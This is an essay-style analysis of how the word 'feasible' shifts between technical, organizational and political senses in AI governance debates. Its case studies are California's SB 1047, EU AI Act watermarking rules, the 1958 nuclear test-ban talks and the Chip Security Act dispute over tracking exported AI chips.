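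Legal feasibility also overlaps with the other kinds. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. An AI inspectorate facing a similar rule would need lawyers and time to get warrants, which is an organizational matter. If the law gave it no power to enter, Congress would have to change the law, which is a political matter. Lawyers may still want to treat legal feasibility separately, because a proposal that courts would strike down needs a different remedy from one that only lacks votes.

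Public managers often use the "strategic triangle" of Mark Moore, a Harvard scholar of public management. Moore and Khagram explain that an organization's leaders should ask what public value it seeks to produce, what sources of legitimacy and support will authorize it and provide its resources, and what operational capabilities it will use or have to develop. In *Creating Public Value*, Moore describes the triangle as a way to spot opportunities and mentally test possible actions before taking them. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, adds that answering each of the three questions is not enough.

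One clear advantage of the triangle is that it covers whether the result is worth having. It also accounts for one kind of dependence, because support brings in resources. But it has no separate place for technology, which would presumably fall under operational capabilities. This suits the head of a parks department, who can usually buy equipment that works, better than it suits AI governance, where a trained and well-funded agency might need a device that nobody knows how to make.

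The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines feasibility as the potential for an option to be implemented. It lists six kinds of factor that affect feasibility, rather than three: geophysical, environmental-ecological, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. Steg, Veldstra and colleagues use the same six and give criteria for assessing each. The IPCC expects the factors to interact. Under its definition, an option's feasibility may change when governments combine it with other options, and increases when they strengthen "enabling conditions" such as finance, innovation and institutional capacity.

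Six headings cover obstacles that three might miss, such as a shortage of land. But none of the IPCC's headings is political, so a government's refusal has to go under socio-cultural or institutional factors, perhaps alongside a shortage of trained officials. In AI governance, where a few governments and firms could block an agreement alone, that would hide whether they were unable or unwilling to act. The IPCC's *Figure Cross-Chapter Box FEASIB.2* also rates ways of adapting to climate change as high, medium or low under each of the six headings, then combines the ratings into a composite. A composite is convenient for comparing options, but like the planner's 12 per cent, it doesn't show what needs fixing.

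### Adding institutions to a climate model

Climate researchers have gone further than AI researchers in measuring how the kinds of feasibility interact. Brutschin (2021) proposed 24 indicators for finding where and when a plan to cut emissions would run into difficulty and identifying trade-offs between kinds of feasibility. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, 2024) added limits on technology and on institutions, separately and together, to eight computer models of the world's energy system and economy.

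A group of climate modellers first looked for the cheapest ways to cut emissions, with the same carbon price everywhere and no limit on what governments could enforce. The most ambitious of these scenarios had about a 50 per cent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C. The modellers then capped the carbon price and the yearly emissions cuts in each region, with tighter caps where governments scored worse on an index of effectiveness. The caps loosened as governments improved. With these institutional limits, the best achievable chance fell to between 5 and 45 per cent, depending on the model and the other assumptions. Limits on technology alone, such as how fast countries can build wind and solar power, mattered much less, and nearly all the models still produced a scenario with a better than even chance of staying below 1.6 °C.

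Other scenarios had a fixed target, a roughly two-thirds chance of staying below 2 °C, and used the carbon price to measure how hard it was to reach. The figures below are for most of the models, compared with the cheapest scenario:

| Limits added | Effect on the carbon price |
|---|---|
| Technology | Changed by less than a factor of 2 |
| Institutions | 2 to 3 times as high in the countries with the most capable governments |
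| Both | 3 to 4 times as high in those countries |

The two kinds of limit made each other worse. When countries with weak institutions cut emissions slowly, the others have to cut theirs faster, so the same limits on how quickly they can build wind and solar plants restrict them more. Improvements in one area can likewise reduce the effect of limits in another. When Bertram and colleagues assumed lower energy demand in rich countries and faster electrification, with both sets of limits still in place, the price in the most capable countries only doubled.

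The carbon price here rises as the other limits tighten, so cost is a result of those limits rather than another kind of feasibility. The same approach suits AI proposals, where "too expensive" often means that a cheaper design would need access or staff that nobody is willing to provide.

The study is an imperfect guide to what institutions can do. The caps rely partly on how fast countries cut sulphur dioxide pollution in the past, which reflects governments' willingness as well as their ability. The models also leave out some feedbacks, such as whether lower energy demand would help institutions improve faster. The 5 to 45 per cent range is a ceiling, since it assumes that governments act as ambitiously as their institutions allow. It is comparable to the 40 per cent chance in the invented treaty example that the system works and an inspectorate can run it, which does not account for whether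 the states would adopt it.

The earlier figure of 50 per cent was a valid answer to a question about technology and cost that assumed governments everywhere could enforce whatever the plan required. It would mislead only if somebody presented it as the chance that the world will succeed.

### Whether dependence defeats the distinction

Bertram and colleagues could find out how much institutions matter only because they switched the institutional limits on and off while leaving the technological ones unchanged. They could not have made this comparison if the two were a single quantity. The three kinds of feasibility can therefore be distinct even if they depend on each other, and studying that dependence requires distinguishing them.

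The objection does succeed against the cruder practice of giving a proposal three independent scores. Harack and colleagues are right that anyone mapping the possible agreements has to consider politics and technology together. Nobody can say whether it is technically feasible to verify an AI treaty until someone decides whether inspectors can enter, which chips the treaty covers and where the sensitive computing will take place. Those are political choices, and they affect what the engineers have to do.

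But once the choices are fixed, each question needs its own evidence. Engineers can test whether a network device produces reliable commitments without knowing whether China or the United States would sign an agreement. A pilot inspection can show how many chips a team can check in a day. Neither test shows what a government would decide, although a good result might influence the decision. The separate answers are useful as long as each includes its conditions, for example "engineers could have this system working in three years, if governments pay for it and let inspectors in".

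## How arguments move from one sense of feasible to another

In public debate, people usually leave out the conditions, and a word such as "feasible", "workable" or "effective" can then change meaning from one sentence to the next. Philosophers call this equivocation. An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses, which makes the conclusion seem to follow when it doesn't.

The debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, has many examples of this shift. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters. In March 2024, when the bill was still in the state Senate, the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other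 business groups called its requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible" (CalChamber 2024). That phrase mixes a complaint about drafting with one about cost or convenience and another about engineering.

Five arguments of this kind come up often in AI governance. In each one below, italics mark the word whose meaning shifts.

### It can be built, so it can be done

1. Engineers can build the mechanism, so the proposal is *feasible*.
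2. A government can rely on a *feasible* proposal to produce its result.
3. Therefore a government can rely on this proposal to produce its result.

"Feasible" means "possible to engineer" in the first premise and "likely to succeed all the way through" in the second. The argument is valid only if we add the premise that the people who must operate and adopt the mechanism are able and willing to do so. That premise is sometimes true. For example, a company that wants to put an invisible mark on pictures from its own image generator writes and runs the software itself and needs nobody else's consent, so little else can go wrong once its engineers succeed.

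Proponents use this argument, for example, when they treat a working prototype of a chip that reports its location as a reason to expect less smuggling. They also argue from promises instead of prototypes. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected to SB 1047 in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), writing that nobody yet had the standardised evaluations a developer would need to confirm that a model could cause critical harm. She and seven other House members later made similar points to Newsom. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, that many leading AI companies had already agreed to such testing as part of their voluntary commitments to the White House.

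The promise shows that the companies were willing to run tests and presumably able to run some. It doesn't show that the tests could tell a dangerous model from a safe one, which was Lofgren's point. But by then the bill required only reasonable care, and a developer could probably have met that standard with the best tests available. So Gandhi seems to have been right about what the amended bill required, even though Lofgren also seems to have been right about the science.

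### Nobody will agree, so it cannot work

1. The parties whose consent the scheme needs will refuse it, so the scheme *cannot work*.
2. Nobody should spend money developing a scheme that *cannot work*.
3. Therefore nobody should spend money developing this scheme.

The first premise means that the scheme will never start, and the second means that it would fail even if it did. The missing premise is that the parties would keep refusing no matter how good the scheme became. That could be true of a club in which AI companies tell each other about near-accidents, because such a club consists of little besides its members' willingness to talk. If they all refuse on principle, engineers can't develop anything that might change their minds.

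Critics use political opposition to argue that ambitious proposals, such as an international pause on AI development, are technically or organizationally infeasible. The history of California's SB 1047 shows why this inference is risky. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and both chambers approved the final one, so it lacked only the governor's approval. In explaining his veto, Newsom (2024) did not claim that developers couldn't build the safeguards or that the state couldn't administer them. He later signed SB 53, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls a "pared-back successor", though it still includes whistleblower protections and a civil penalty for companies that don't comply, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The veto was good evidence of what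 Newsom thought of one text in 2024, but it was no evidence about whether, for example, a developer can shut down its own model.

### It is untested at scale, so nobody should require it

1. Nobody has shown that the measure works at scale, so it is not *ready*.
2. A legislature should not require a measure that is not *ready*.
3. Therefore a legislature should not require this measure.

Here the meaning of "not ready" shifts from "lacking evidence" to "likely to fail". The argument can also prevent the missing evidence from being gathered, because firms may have no reason to use a costly measure at scale until the law requires it.

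Critics who would delay a requirement until there is evidence that it can work need a further premise, either that the evidence will arrive without the requirement or that a failure would do more harm than the delay. Both are true of most new medicines. A drug company will pay for trials because it hopes to sell the drug, and a bad drug can kill people. The premise was much weaker for car exhausts. In 1970 the US Congress required cuts of about 90 per cent in several pollutants, which carmakers said they could not achieve in time. Regulators extended some deadlines, but manufacturers were fitting catalytic converters to most new American cars by the 1975 model year.

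Lofgren called SB 1047's requirements premature because the science behind them was underdeveloped. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, wrote that the bill assumed there were standards for measuring the risk of misuse and error, when there were none. CalChamber wanted the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work first. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave the standard answer in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), writing that if legislators wait until standards are completely clear, they will never pass anything.

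Wiener also pointed out that NIST, the US government's standards institute, had just issued detailed draft guidance on managing the risks of powerful models, which he took as a sign that a mandate could work. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) cited draft guidance from the same month as a sign that the federal government was already acting and California did not need to. Neither side had shown that the recommended tests were accurate.

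Wiener was right that some requirements have to come before complete evidence, but that doesn't show that this one would have produced the evidence. Gandhi plausibly argued that the bill would give developers an incentive to improve safety, but offered no comparable case. Legislators can reduce the risk by phasing a duty in. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly committee considered in June 2024 delayed compulsory outside audits until 2028, which would have given auditors more than three years to learn the job.

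### The agency lacks staff, so the rule is unworkable

1. The agency does not have the staff to enforce the rule, so the rule is *unenforceable*.
2. A legislature should not pass an *unenforceable* rule.
3. Therefore a legislature should not pass this rule.

A rule that nobody could enforce today may be easy to enforce after two years of hiring. The argument that a rule is infeasible because the agency lacks staff assumes that the agency cannot hire enough people before the rule takes effect, and that no narrower rule would suit the staff it has. Both assumptions would hold for a rule that takes effect next month and needs two hundred examiners with security clearances.

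CalChamber came close to this argument when it objected to the "ambiguous and ambitious purview" of a new Frontier Model Division, which would have had to develop novel safety tests. The June version let the division charge fees to cover its costs, which addressed the funding but not where the experts would come from. The final bill dropped the division and left the remaining regulations to the state's existing Government Operations Agency, which reduced the staffing problem because there was less work to do.

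In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) examined SB 1047 and four other US proposals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found that four of the five rest on the assumption that government has enough talent for technical tasks such as setting standards. If that assumption is false, they conclude that most of these proposals would need provisions to train, attract or keep staff, not that the proposals are unworkable. That is usually the better inference, provided someone also checks whether there are enough qualified people to recruit. A proponent who answers every doubt about an agency's capacity by proposing more funding is applying the "it can be built" argument to the agency.

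### It can be evaded, so it is useless

1. Some developers can get round the rule, so the rule is not *effective*.
2. A rule that is not *effective* is not worth having.
3. Therefore this rule is not worth having.

A rule that fails to stop everyone is not completely effective, but it can still do some good. Evasion makes it worthless if a single case would defeat the rule's purpose, or if evasion is so easy that everyone the rule needs to stop would manage it. A single case is enough when the purpose is to keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, because once one thief has published them, anybody can make a copy.

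Newsom's main argument against SB 1047 was similar. The bill covered only the largest models, and he said smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers could go on building cheaper but harmful models "unchecked". A model below the threshold is outside the rule rather than evading it, but the inference is the same. Newsom's phrase suggests a premise that would repair it, that partial protection is worse than none because it makes people careless. This could be true, but he gave no evidence for it in his veto message. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, so Newsom evidently came to accept a law with much the same gap.

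A rule requiring AI-generated pictures to be marked can both help and mislead viewers if some of those pictures go unmarked. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, and that 400 of those 500 carry a mark that software can detect. A viewer with the software can identify those 400 for certain. Of the 600 unmarked pictures, 100 are AI-made, so an unmarked picture has a one in six chance of being AI-made, compared with one in two if no pictures were marked. But a viewer who treats a missing mark as proof that a picture is genuine will be wrong one time in six, and people who meant to deceive probably made many of those 100 pictures.

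### Why critics have more of these arguments

Only the argument from "it can be built" mainly helps proponents. The other four mostly help critics, though a proponent of voluntary standards can use any of them against a compulsory rule.

The imbalance arises innocently, because a proposal's supporters have to defend all three kinds of feasibility, while a critic has to defeat just one. A critic who shows that the Senate will reject a bill this year has shown that the bill will not take effect this year, but would be wrong to conclude from this that the engineering is poor or that nobody should work on it. Supporters are tempted to address only the kind of feasibility they find easiest and let the audience assume that their answer covers the other two.

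### How cost enters "technically feasible"

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. The Act limits this requirement to what is technically feasible. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the provision, which says the technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible".

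Some qualification of this kind was probably unavoidable. The law firm Covington notes that, according to the draft official guidelines, no single marking technique currently meets all four requirements, so providers have to combine several. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* adds that robust marking remains limited, particularly for text.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a solution as technically feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology, methods and engineering practices, in the architecture and environment concerned. The guidelines call this an "objective notion" that doesn't depend on the resources of any one provider. A start-up with three engineers therefore can't cite a lack of staff as evidence that marking is technically infeasible. This definition separates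 technical feasibility from organizational feasibility, which most legislation doesn't do.

Cost comes back by another route. Providers must meet the four requirements as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the state of the art and the costs of implementation. The European Commission accepts that these costs may sometimes be out of proportion to a small gain, and describes three narrow cases in which providers can do less:

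- An AI system built into a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, may use a weaker kind of mark if the risk of deception is low and the output can't leave the product.
- Strictly technical output for use inside a company needs no mark if only a limited group of professionals will see it and the company has safeguards against misuse.
- Live content that nobody records, for example in a video game, may go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and the users know that an AI is generating it.

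Only the exemption for live content depends on whether marking is technically feasible. The other two exemptions rest on a judgment that full marking would not be worth the trouble.

Considering cost is reasonable, though Faegre Drinker reports that cost alone does not exempt anyone, and the guidelines give no figure for how high a cost is acceptable. When a provider says that robust marking of text "isn't technically feasible", it may mean that nobody has a method, or that a method exists but costs more than the provider thinks it is worth. A regulator can find out which by asking whether the provider would mark text robustly if doing so were free. Under the guidelines, robust marks should also withstand "adversarial attacks", but the guidelines don't specify how skilled an attacker the provider must plan for and leave that to the state of the art.

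The wording also contains a mild form of the "untested at scale" problem. Providers don't have to use a solution that nobody has developed or put on the market, so the law doesn't require them to invent a better watermark. But they must keep up with the state of the art, so once a better method becomes accepted good practice, a provider can't cite a shortage of engineering time as a reason not to adopt it. That gives companies that sell marking tools a reason to improve them.

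### What negotiators made of a technical finding in 1958

Diplomats had similar trouble with the word "feasible" in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to know whether they could detect violations. Scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva for seven weeks that summer. They agreed that it was technically feasible to set up a "workable and effective" control system, with certain capabilities and limitations.

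The system needed 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. With around 30 people at each, that meant some 5,000 specialists in an organization that did not exist. The system was supposed to detect underground explosions as small as about five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. But each year perhaps 20 to 100 earthquakes would look like explosions of at least that size, and inspectors would need to be able to visit the sites.

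The scientists could measure how well instruments detect explosions. But judging whether a system that misses a four-kiloton test is "effective" also requires deciding how much such a test would matter, and that was for governments to decide.

President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban the day after the conference ended, and the experts' report became the basis of the talks. Soviet negotiators treated the technical question as closed. They refused to reopen it in January 1959, when the Americans presented data from new underground tests which suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The two sides also disagreed about much that the scientists had left open, including who would staff the posts on Soviet soil, who could order an inspection, and how many inspections there would be. American opponents of a ban made the opposite mistake.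 They cited calculations that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, and concluded that a ban would be worthless. That followed only if such secret tests would be worth their expense and risk to the Soviet Union.

In 1963 the three governments reached agreement by changing their goal. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor with its own equipment, but did not ban underground tests. The treaty therefore needed no control posts or inspectors.

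### Telling shorthand from confusion

A reasonable objection is that people speak in shorthand and context usually makes their meaning clear. When a chip designer tells other chip designers that a sealed counter is feasible, they understand that the claim is about engineering, not support in Congress. CalChamber wrote of "technically infeasible" requirements at the start of a letter, then explained each complaint separately. A legislator who read the whole letter was unlikely to mistake a concern about liability for one about engineering.

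The reply is right about many cases. To tell which, a reader can restate the claim in its five parts (agent, action, outcome, context and date), using only what the author's evidence supports, and then ask whether the author would still assert it and whether the conclusion still follows. If both are true, the original wording was harmless shorthand. Otherwise the argument depended on the ambiguity.

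CalChamber's best technical objection is partly right. The March version of SB 1047 asked developers to determine, before training a model, that it would not have hazardous capabilities. The coalition called this a catch-22, since developers have to train a model before they can test it, and the Chamber of Progress (2024), another industry group, also called the determination effectively impossible. Stated in full, the claim is that no developer can use any test to establish that a model is safe before the model exists. That comes close to a hard constraint, and the coalition would surely have stood by it. But the coalition also concluded that the bill would prevent developers from training frontier models. This didn't follow, because a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it first adopted safeguards, such as the ability to shut the model down. The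 objection also no longer applied to the June version, under which developers would assess a model's risks after training it.

In late August, SIIA and CTA told Newsom that the bill would force developers "to attempt the impossible" by anticipating and mitigating every way that people might misuse their models. A developer indeed cannot prevent every future misuse, but the bill on Newsom's desk required reasonable care and let developers design their own safety protocols, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out. To show that this bill was infeasible, the two associations would have to argue that a developer spending over $100 million on a model cannot take reasonable care against mass casualties, which is much harder to defend. Anthropic (2024), which expected to be subject to the bill, told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed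 its costs, though it wasn't certain.

Some claims are too vague to restate. The trade association NetChoice (2024) and its allies endorsed a remark by the eight House members that it is "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". Nobody can check whether this is true without knowing which outcomes are meant.

The test's weakness is that the assessor has to guess what an author would say. Amendments to a bill can provide better evidence, because they change the outcome and show who changes their mind. By August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce no longer called any part of SB 1047 infeasible or impossible. It objected to liability, compliance costs and vague definitions, and opposed the bill as strongly as before. The amendments may have resolved its technical objections, but the Chamber wrote that they failed to address the vast majority of its core concerns, which suggests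 that most of those concerns had never been technical.

### Listing what a proposal assumes

The restatement test works on one claim at a time and can miss an assumption that nobody has put into words. CSET's method helps with this. Narayanan and colleagues ask four questions about each proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They then check whether the answers fit together. If a proposal gives auditors a job, for instance, it assumes that there are auditors who can do it. They sort assumptions into factual ones about the world, capacity assumptions about people and resources, mechanism assumptions about whether techniques are feasible and effective, and normative ones about what ought to happen. Applied to SB 1047, this gives a list like the following:

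| What SB 1047 assumes | Kind |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI could cause a catastrophe | Factual |
| The computing used in training is a usable guide to risk | Mechanism |
| Developers can shut a model down completely | Mechanism |
| Cloud companies can cut off a customer completely | Mechanism |
| Independent auditors have the skill and access they need | Capacity |
| Developers can turn general guidance into working procedures | Capacity |
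| Government should do most of the overseeing | Normative |

Anyone who calls the bill unworkable can now say which line is false. Newsom and the California Chamber of Commerce rejected the line about computing, while Lofgren doubted that developers had adequate guidance to put into practice. People could investigate these different objections without settling whether California should regulate AI.

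To use the list as a check on feasibility, an assessor should add a date beside each line and a separate category for adoption. Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to govern because the proposals they studied rarely discussed timing. They also treat political will mainly as something that helps officials and firms do their jobs, so the list doesn't cover whether a proposal will be adopted. For SB 1047, the missing line would be "the governor will sign", and the bill failed because he vetoed it.

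The wording of each line also needs care. Under the question of which techniques are effective, Narayanan and colleagues list preventing model theft as an assumption that several proposals share. Later they say the assumption is that preventing theft is "technically feasible". A legislator could accept that preventing theft would greatly reduce the danger but doubt that any company can keep its models from a determined foreign intelligence service.

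## The dispute over tracking exported AI chips

Smugglers take American AI chips to China through other countries, despite US export controls. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an estimated 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled this way in 2024. The bill of that name, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some way to check that exported chips have not ended up in the wrong country. Its main sponsors are Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans. Supporters and opponents have argued at length about whether the bill is feasible, and both sides have switched between senses of the word.

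A letter signed by both sponsors and published by Senator Cotton's office (2026) lists recent smuggling cases. One ring bought Nvidia chips through front buyers and stripped off the labels. Another sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand. In a third case, prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to the sponsors, the smugglers used hair dryers to peel the labels off real servers, then stuck the labels on dummy servers to fool auditors.

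### What the bill would require

In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding a version of the bill to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The Secretary could accept any of four kinds:

- periodic inspections or stocktakes at the buyer's approved site;
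- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps them under its secure control, or from another body the Secretary considers reliable;
- "ping-based" location verification, in which a chip answers a signal from a trusted server and the delay limits how far away it can be;
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

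Only the third option requires tracking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described it as tagging every chip that leaves the United States. But the Secretary could also satisfy the bill by having people count chips. Inspectors can already do that, so the bill is technically feasible in at least one form. Whether tracking is feasible is a harder technical question.

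Counting chips has its own weaknesses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a buyer can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that auditors can also fail to recognize evidence they are looking at.

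The June text also does not direct the Secretary to require either a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a remote off-switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Tracking would therefore probably run as software on chips that companies already make. This would be quick to introduce but only as secure as the chips' existing protections.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

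To locate a chip, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server:

distance ≤ ½ × 4 ms × 300 km/ms = 600 km

The chip cannot be farther away than this limit, because congested networks, winding cables and slow processing can only lengthen the delay. Its owner can therefore make it look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The true distance is usually well under the limit, since light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

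Whether 600 kilometres is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a 4-millisecond reply to a server there rules China out. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule China out. The Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. With one server, this would take a round trip of about half a millisecond, so the server would have to be close by and the connection nearly direct. Several servers in different directions could narrow the area further, but somebody would have to install them and protect them from tampering.

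Timing alone shows only that something near the server replied. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Remote attestation prevents this. The server sends a random number that it has never used before, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it. The cheap computer doesn't have the key, so it would have to forward the number to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, and the signed reply would arrive about 17 milliseconds late.

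If the smuggler can extract the key, the cheap computer can sign replies itself and the method fails. This is why Ansari rated attestation as less mature when it has to withstand a hostile state. The Action Fund points out that Nvidia already sells attestation and that prototypes of location verification run on its H100 chips. That is good evidence that attestation is feasible when it doesn't have to withstand a state. Even that version would have made the Super Micro scheme harder, because a cryptographic key can't be moved with a hair dryer as a label can.

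The method also requires chips to be connected to the internet. Some data centres are "air-gapped", or kept off the internet, usually for security, so a remote server can't time replies from them. Smugglers can disconnect their chips too, so a missing reply doesn't show whether a chip has been smuggled. The June text would let the Commerce Department demand a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip is where it should be. If companies tracked a million chips and 1 per cent of them stopped replying each month for innocent reasons, somebody would have to explain 10,000 cases a month, and a few hundred smuggled chips could easily go unnoticed among them. For air-gapped sites, the Department would have to rely on inspections or on statements from companies it trusts.

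### What the trade associations claimed

In July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill. Their main claims were of different kinds:

| Claim | Kind | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the technology at global scale or against adversaries | Technical | A trial in which experts try to fake a chip's location |
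| New security features could slow chips down or create vulnerabilities | Technical | Independent security reviews |
| Many data centres are air-gapped | Technical | A count of these sites and their chips |
| The bill ignores the difficulty of tracking tens of millions of chips and servers, including those already in use | Organizational | A pilot, and a check of companies' sales records |
| Reporting would burden companies that hold export licences | Organizational if they can't do it, political if they don't want to | Estimates of the staff needed |
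| Congress should first give enforcement agencies enough resources | Organizational | The agencies' caseloads and budgets |
| The requirements would undermine trust in American technology | Political | What foreign buyers do |
| Technology mandates should be a last resort | Political | Nothing, because it is a preference |

The associations wanted the standards institute NIST to study the feasibility of tracking before Congress passed a law, but they did not claim that tracking was technically infeasible. Their first claim seems a fair description of the evidence in mid-2025, especially about adversaries. Their point about air gaps is right about pinging, but it doesn't rule out a bill that also allows inspections. The June text also seems to require less work than they feared, because its main requirement applies when chips are exported or transferred, and so apparently doesn't cover chips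 that have already been sold and stay where they are.

They also warned that Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them remotely or by travelling to countries that have them. This is true. In December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But a location check still works if it correctly places a rented chip in Singapore. Remote access is a reason to add another rule, but it doesn't affect whether tracking is feasible.

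### From "feasible to develop" to "feasible"

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, answered the associations in its list of myths and facts. It quotes Nvidia as having said that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and introduces the quotation with the claim that "Nvidia itself admits feasibility". Later on the page, the Action Fund writes that "industry concedes feasibility" and concludes that the choice is clear.

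This version replaces one company with an industry and drops the words "technically" and "to develop". In full, Nvidia's statement would be roughly that it can feasibly write software to make its chips report their approximate location. The quoted statement includes no adversary, number of chips or date. The bill allows about a year to achieve "reliable verification" that nobody has diverted a chip, even when smugglers are trying to hide it. Nvidia could consistently believe that it can write the software but doubt that the software would provide this verification.

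The Action Fund was answering the claim that "the technology isn't feasible", so it was reasonable to quote an engineering judgment, and the prototypes support that judgment. Its mistake was to treat feasibility as settled and dismiss a feasibility study as "unnecessary delay". A study could cover what Nvidia's statement leaves out, such as whether a smuggler can fake the reply.

Its other claims are also of several kinds. The technical claims are that tracking needs only a software update and can't reveal what a chip is computing. The organizational claim is that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. One political claim is that companies resist because they profit from every chip sold, wherever it ends up. That may explain the industry's opposition, but it isn't evidence about the technology. The Action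 Fund's better political argument is that the United States could safely sell chips to more countries if it could check where they went, which gives chipmakers a reason to accept tracking.

The Action Fund also overstates the bill's protections, at least as they stood in June 2026. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" off-switches and spyware. The June text says only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms such as an off-switch, which is weaker than a ban. The text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. A foreign buyer worried about American surveillance might see the same record as a surveillance tool.

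### Was the industry's demand circular?

The Action Fund accuses the associations of creating a "Catch-22", in which they oppose the deployment that would test the technology and then argue against the bill because the technology is "untested at scale".

The associations' letter asked for technical standards, tests in realistic conditions and a review led by NIST. A pilot with a few thousand chips in several countries, and a team paid to try to evade the tracking, could have supplied much of this evidence without a law. The charge would be right if the associations had gone further and insisted that tracking work worldwide before Congress could require it, because chipmakers had little reason to pay for that voluntarily. The Action Fund describes the associations as wanting "years" of further review, but they gave no length of time.

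A better reason to criticise them is that they set no deadline and did not say what result would satisfy them, which made their demand open-ended rather than circular. The companies they represent were also best placed to run the tests.

Later events further weaken the Catch-22 charge. Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in late 2025, and within a year it covered more than 100,000 chips. Some evidence about deployment could therefore come without a mandate, though Congress was threatening one throughout. The June text takes a sensible middle course by ordering the Commerce Department to assess the possible mechanisms, consult outside experts and report within 210 days, before the main rule is due. The bill's supporters would get a deadline, and the associations would get a study, although the Commerce Department would lead it instead of NIST.

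### What the events of 2026 are evidence of

On 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). This is barely a technical claim, since almost any untested device is potentially infeasible. The SIA did not name a step that engineers could not carry out, and "on-chip" does not cover the inspections that the bill would later allow. The statement is much better evidence about politics, because in it the industry's main trade group signaled to Congress that it would fight the bill. Nvidia belongs to the SIA, so readers could find it associated with both "technically feasible" and "potentially infeasible". The two phrases don't contradict each other, but neither is very informative until someone specifies what the mechanism must do.

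Later that month, Cotton and Huizenga asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to require technical measures against smuggling without waiting for the bill. They admitted that "no tool is foolproof". If the Secretary already has this power, as their request implies, he alone could adopt part of the proposal while Congress was still debating it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while other accounts give a count of 42 to 0. The difference matters a little because only a recorded vote commits each member publicly. Either way, the bill had support from both parties, which is evidence against the claim that it was politically hopeless but doesn't bear on the technical question of whether a smuggler can fake a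 chip's location.

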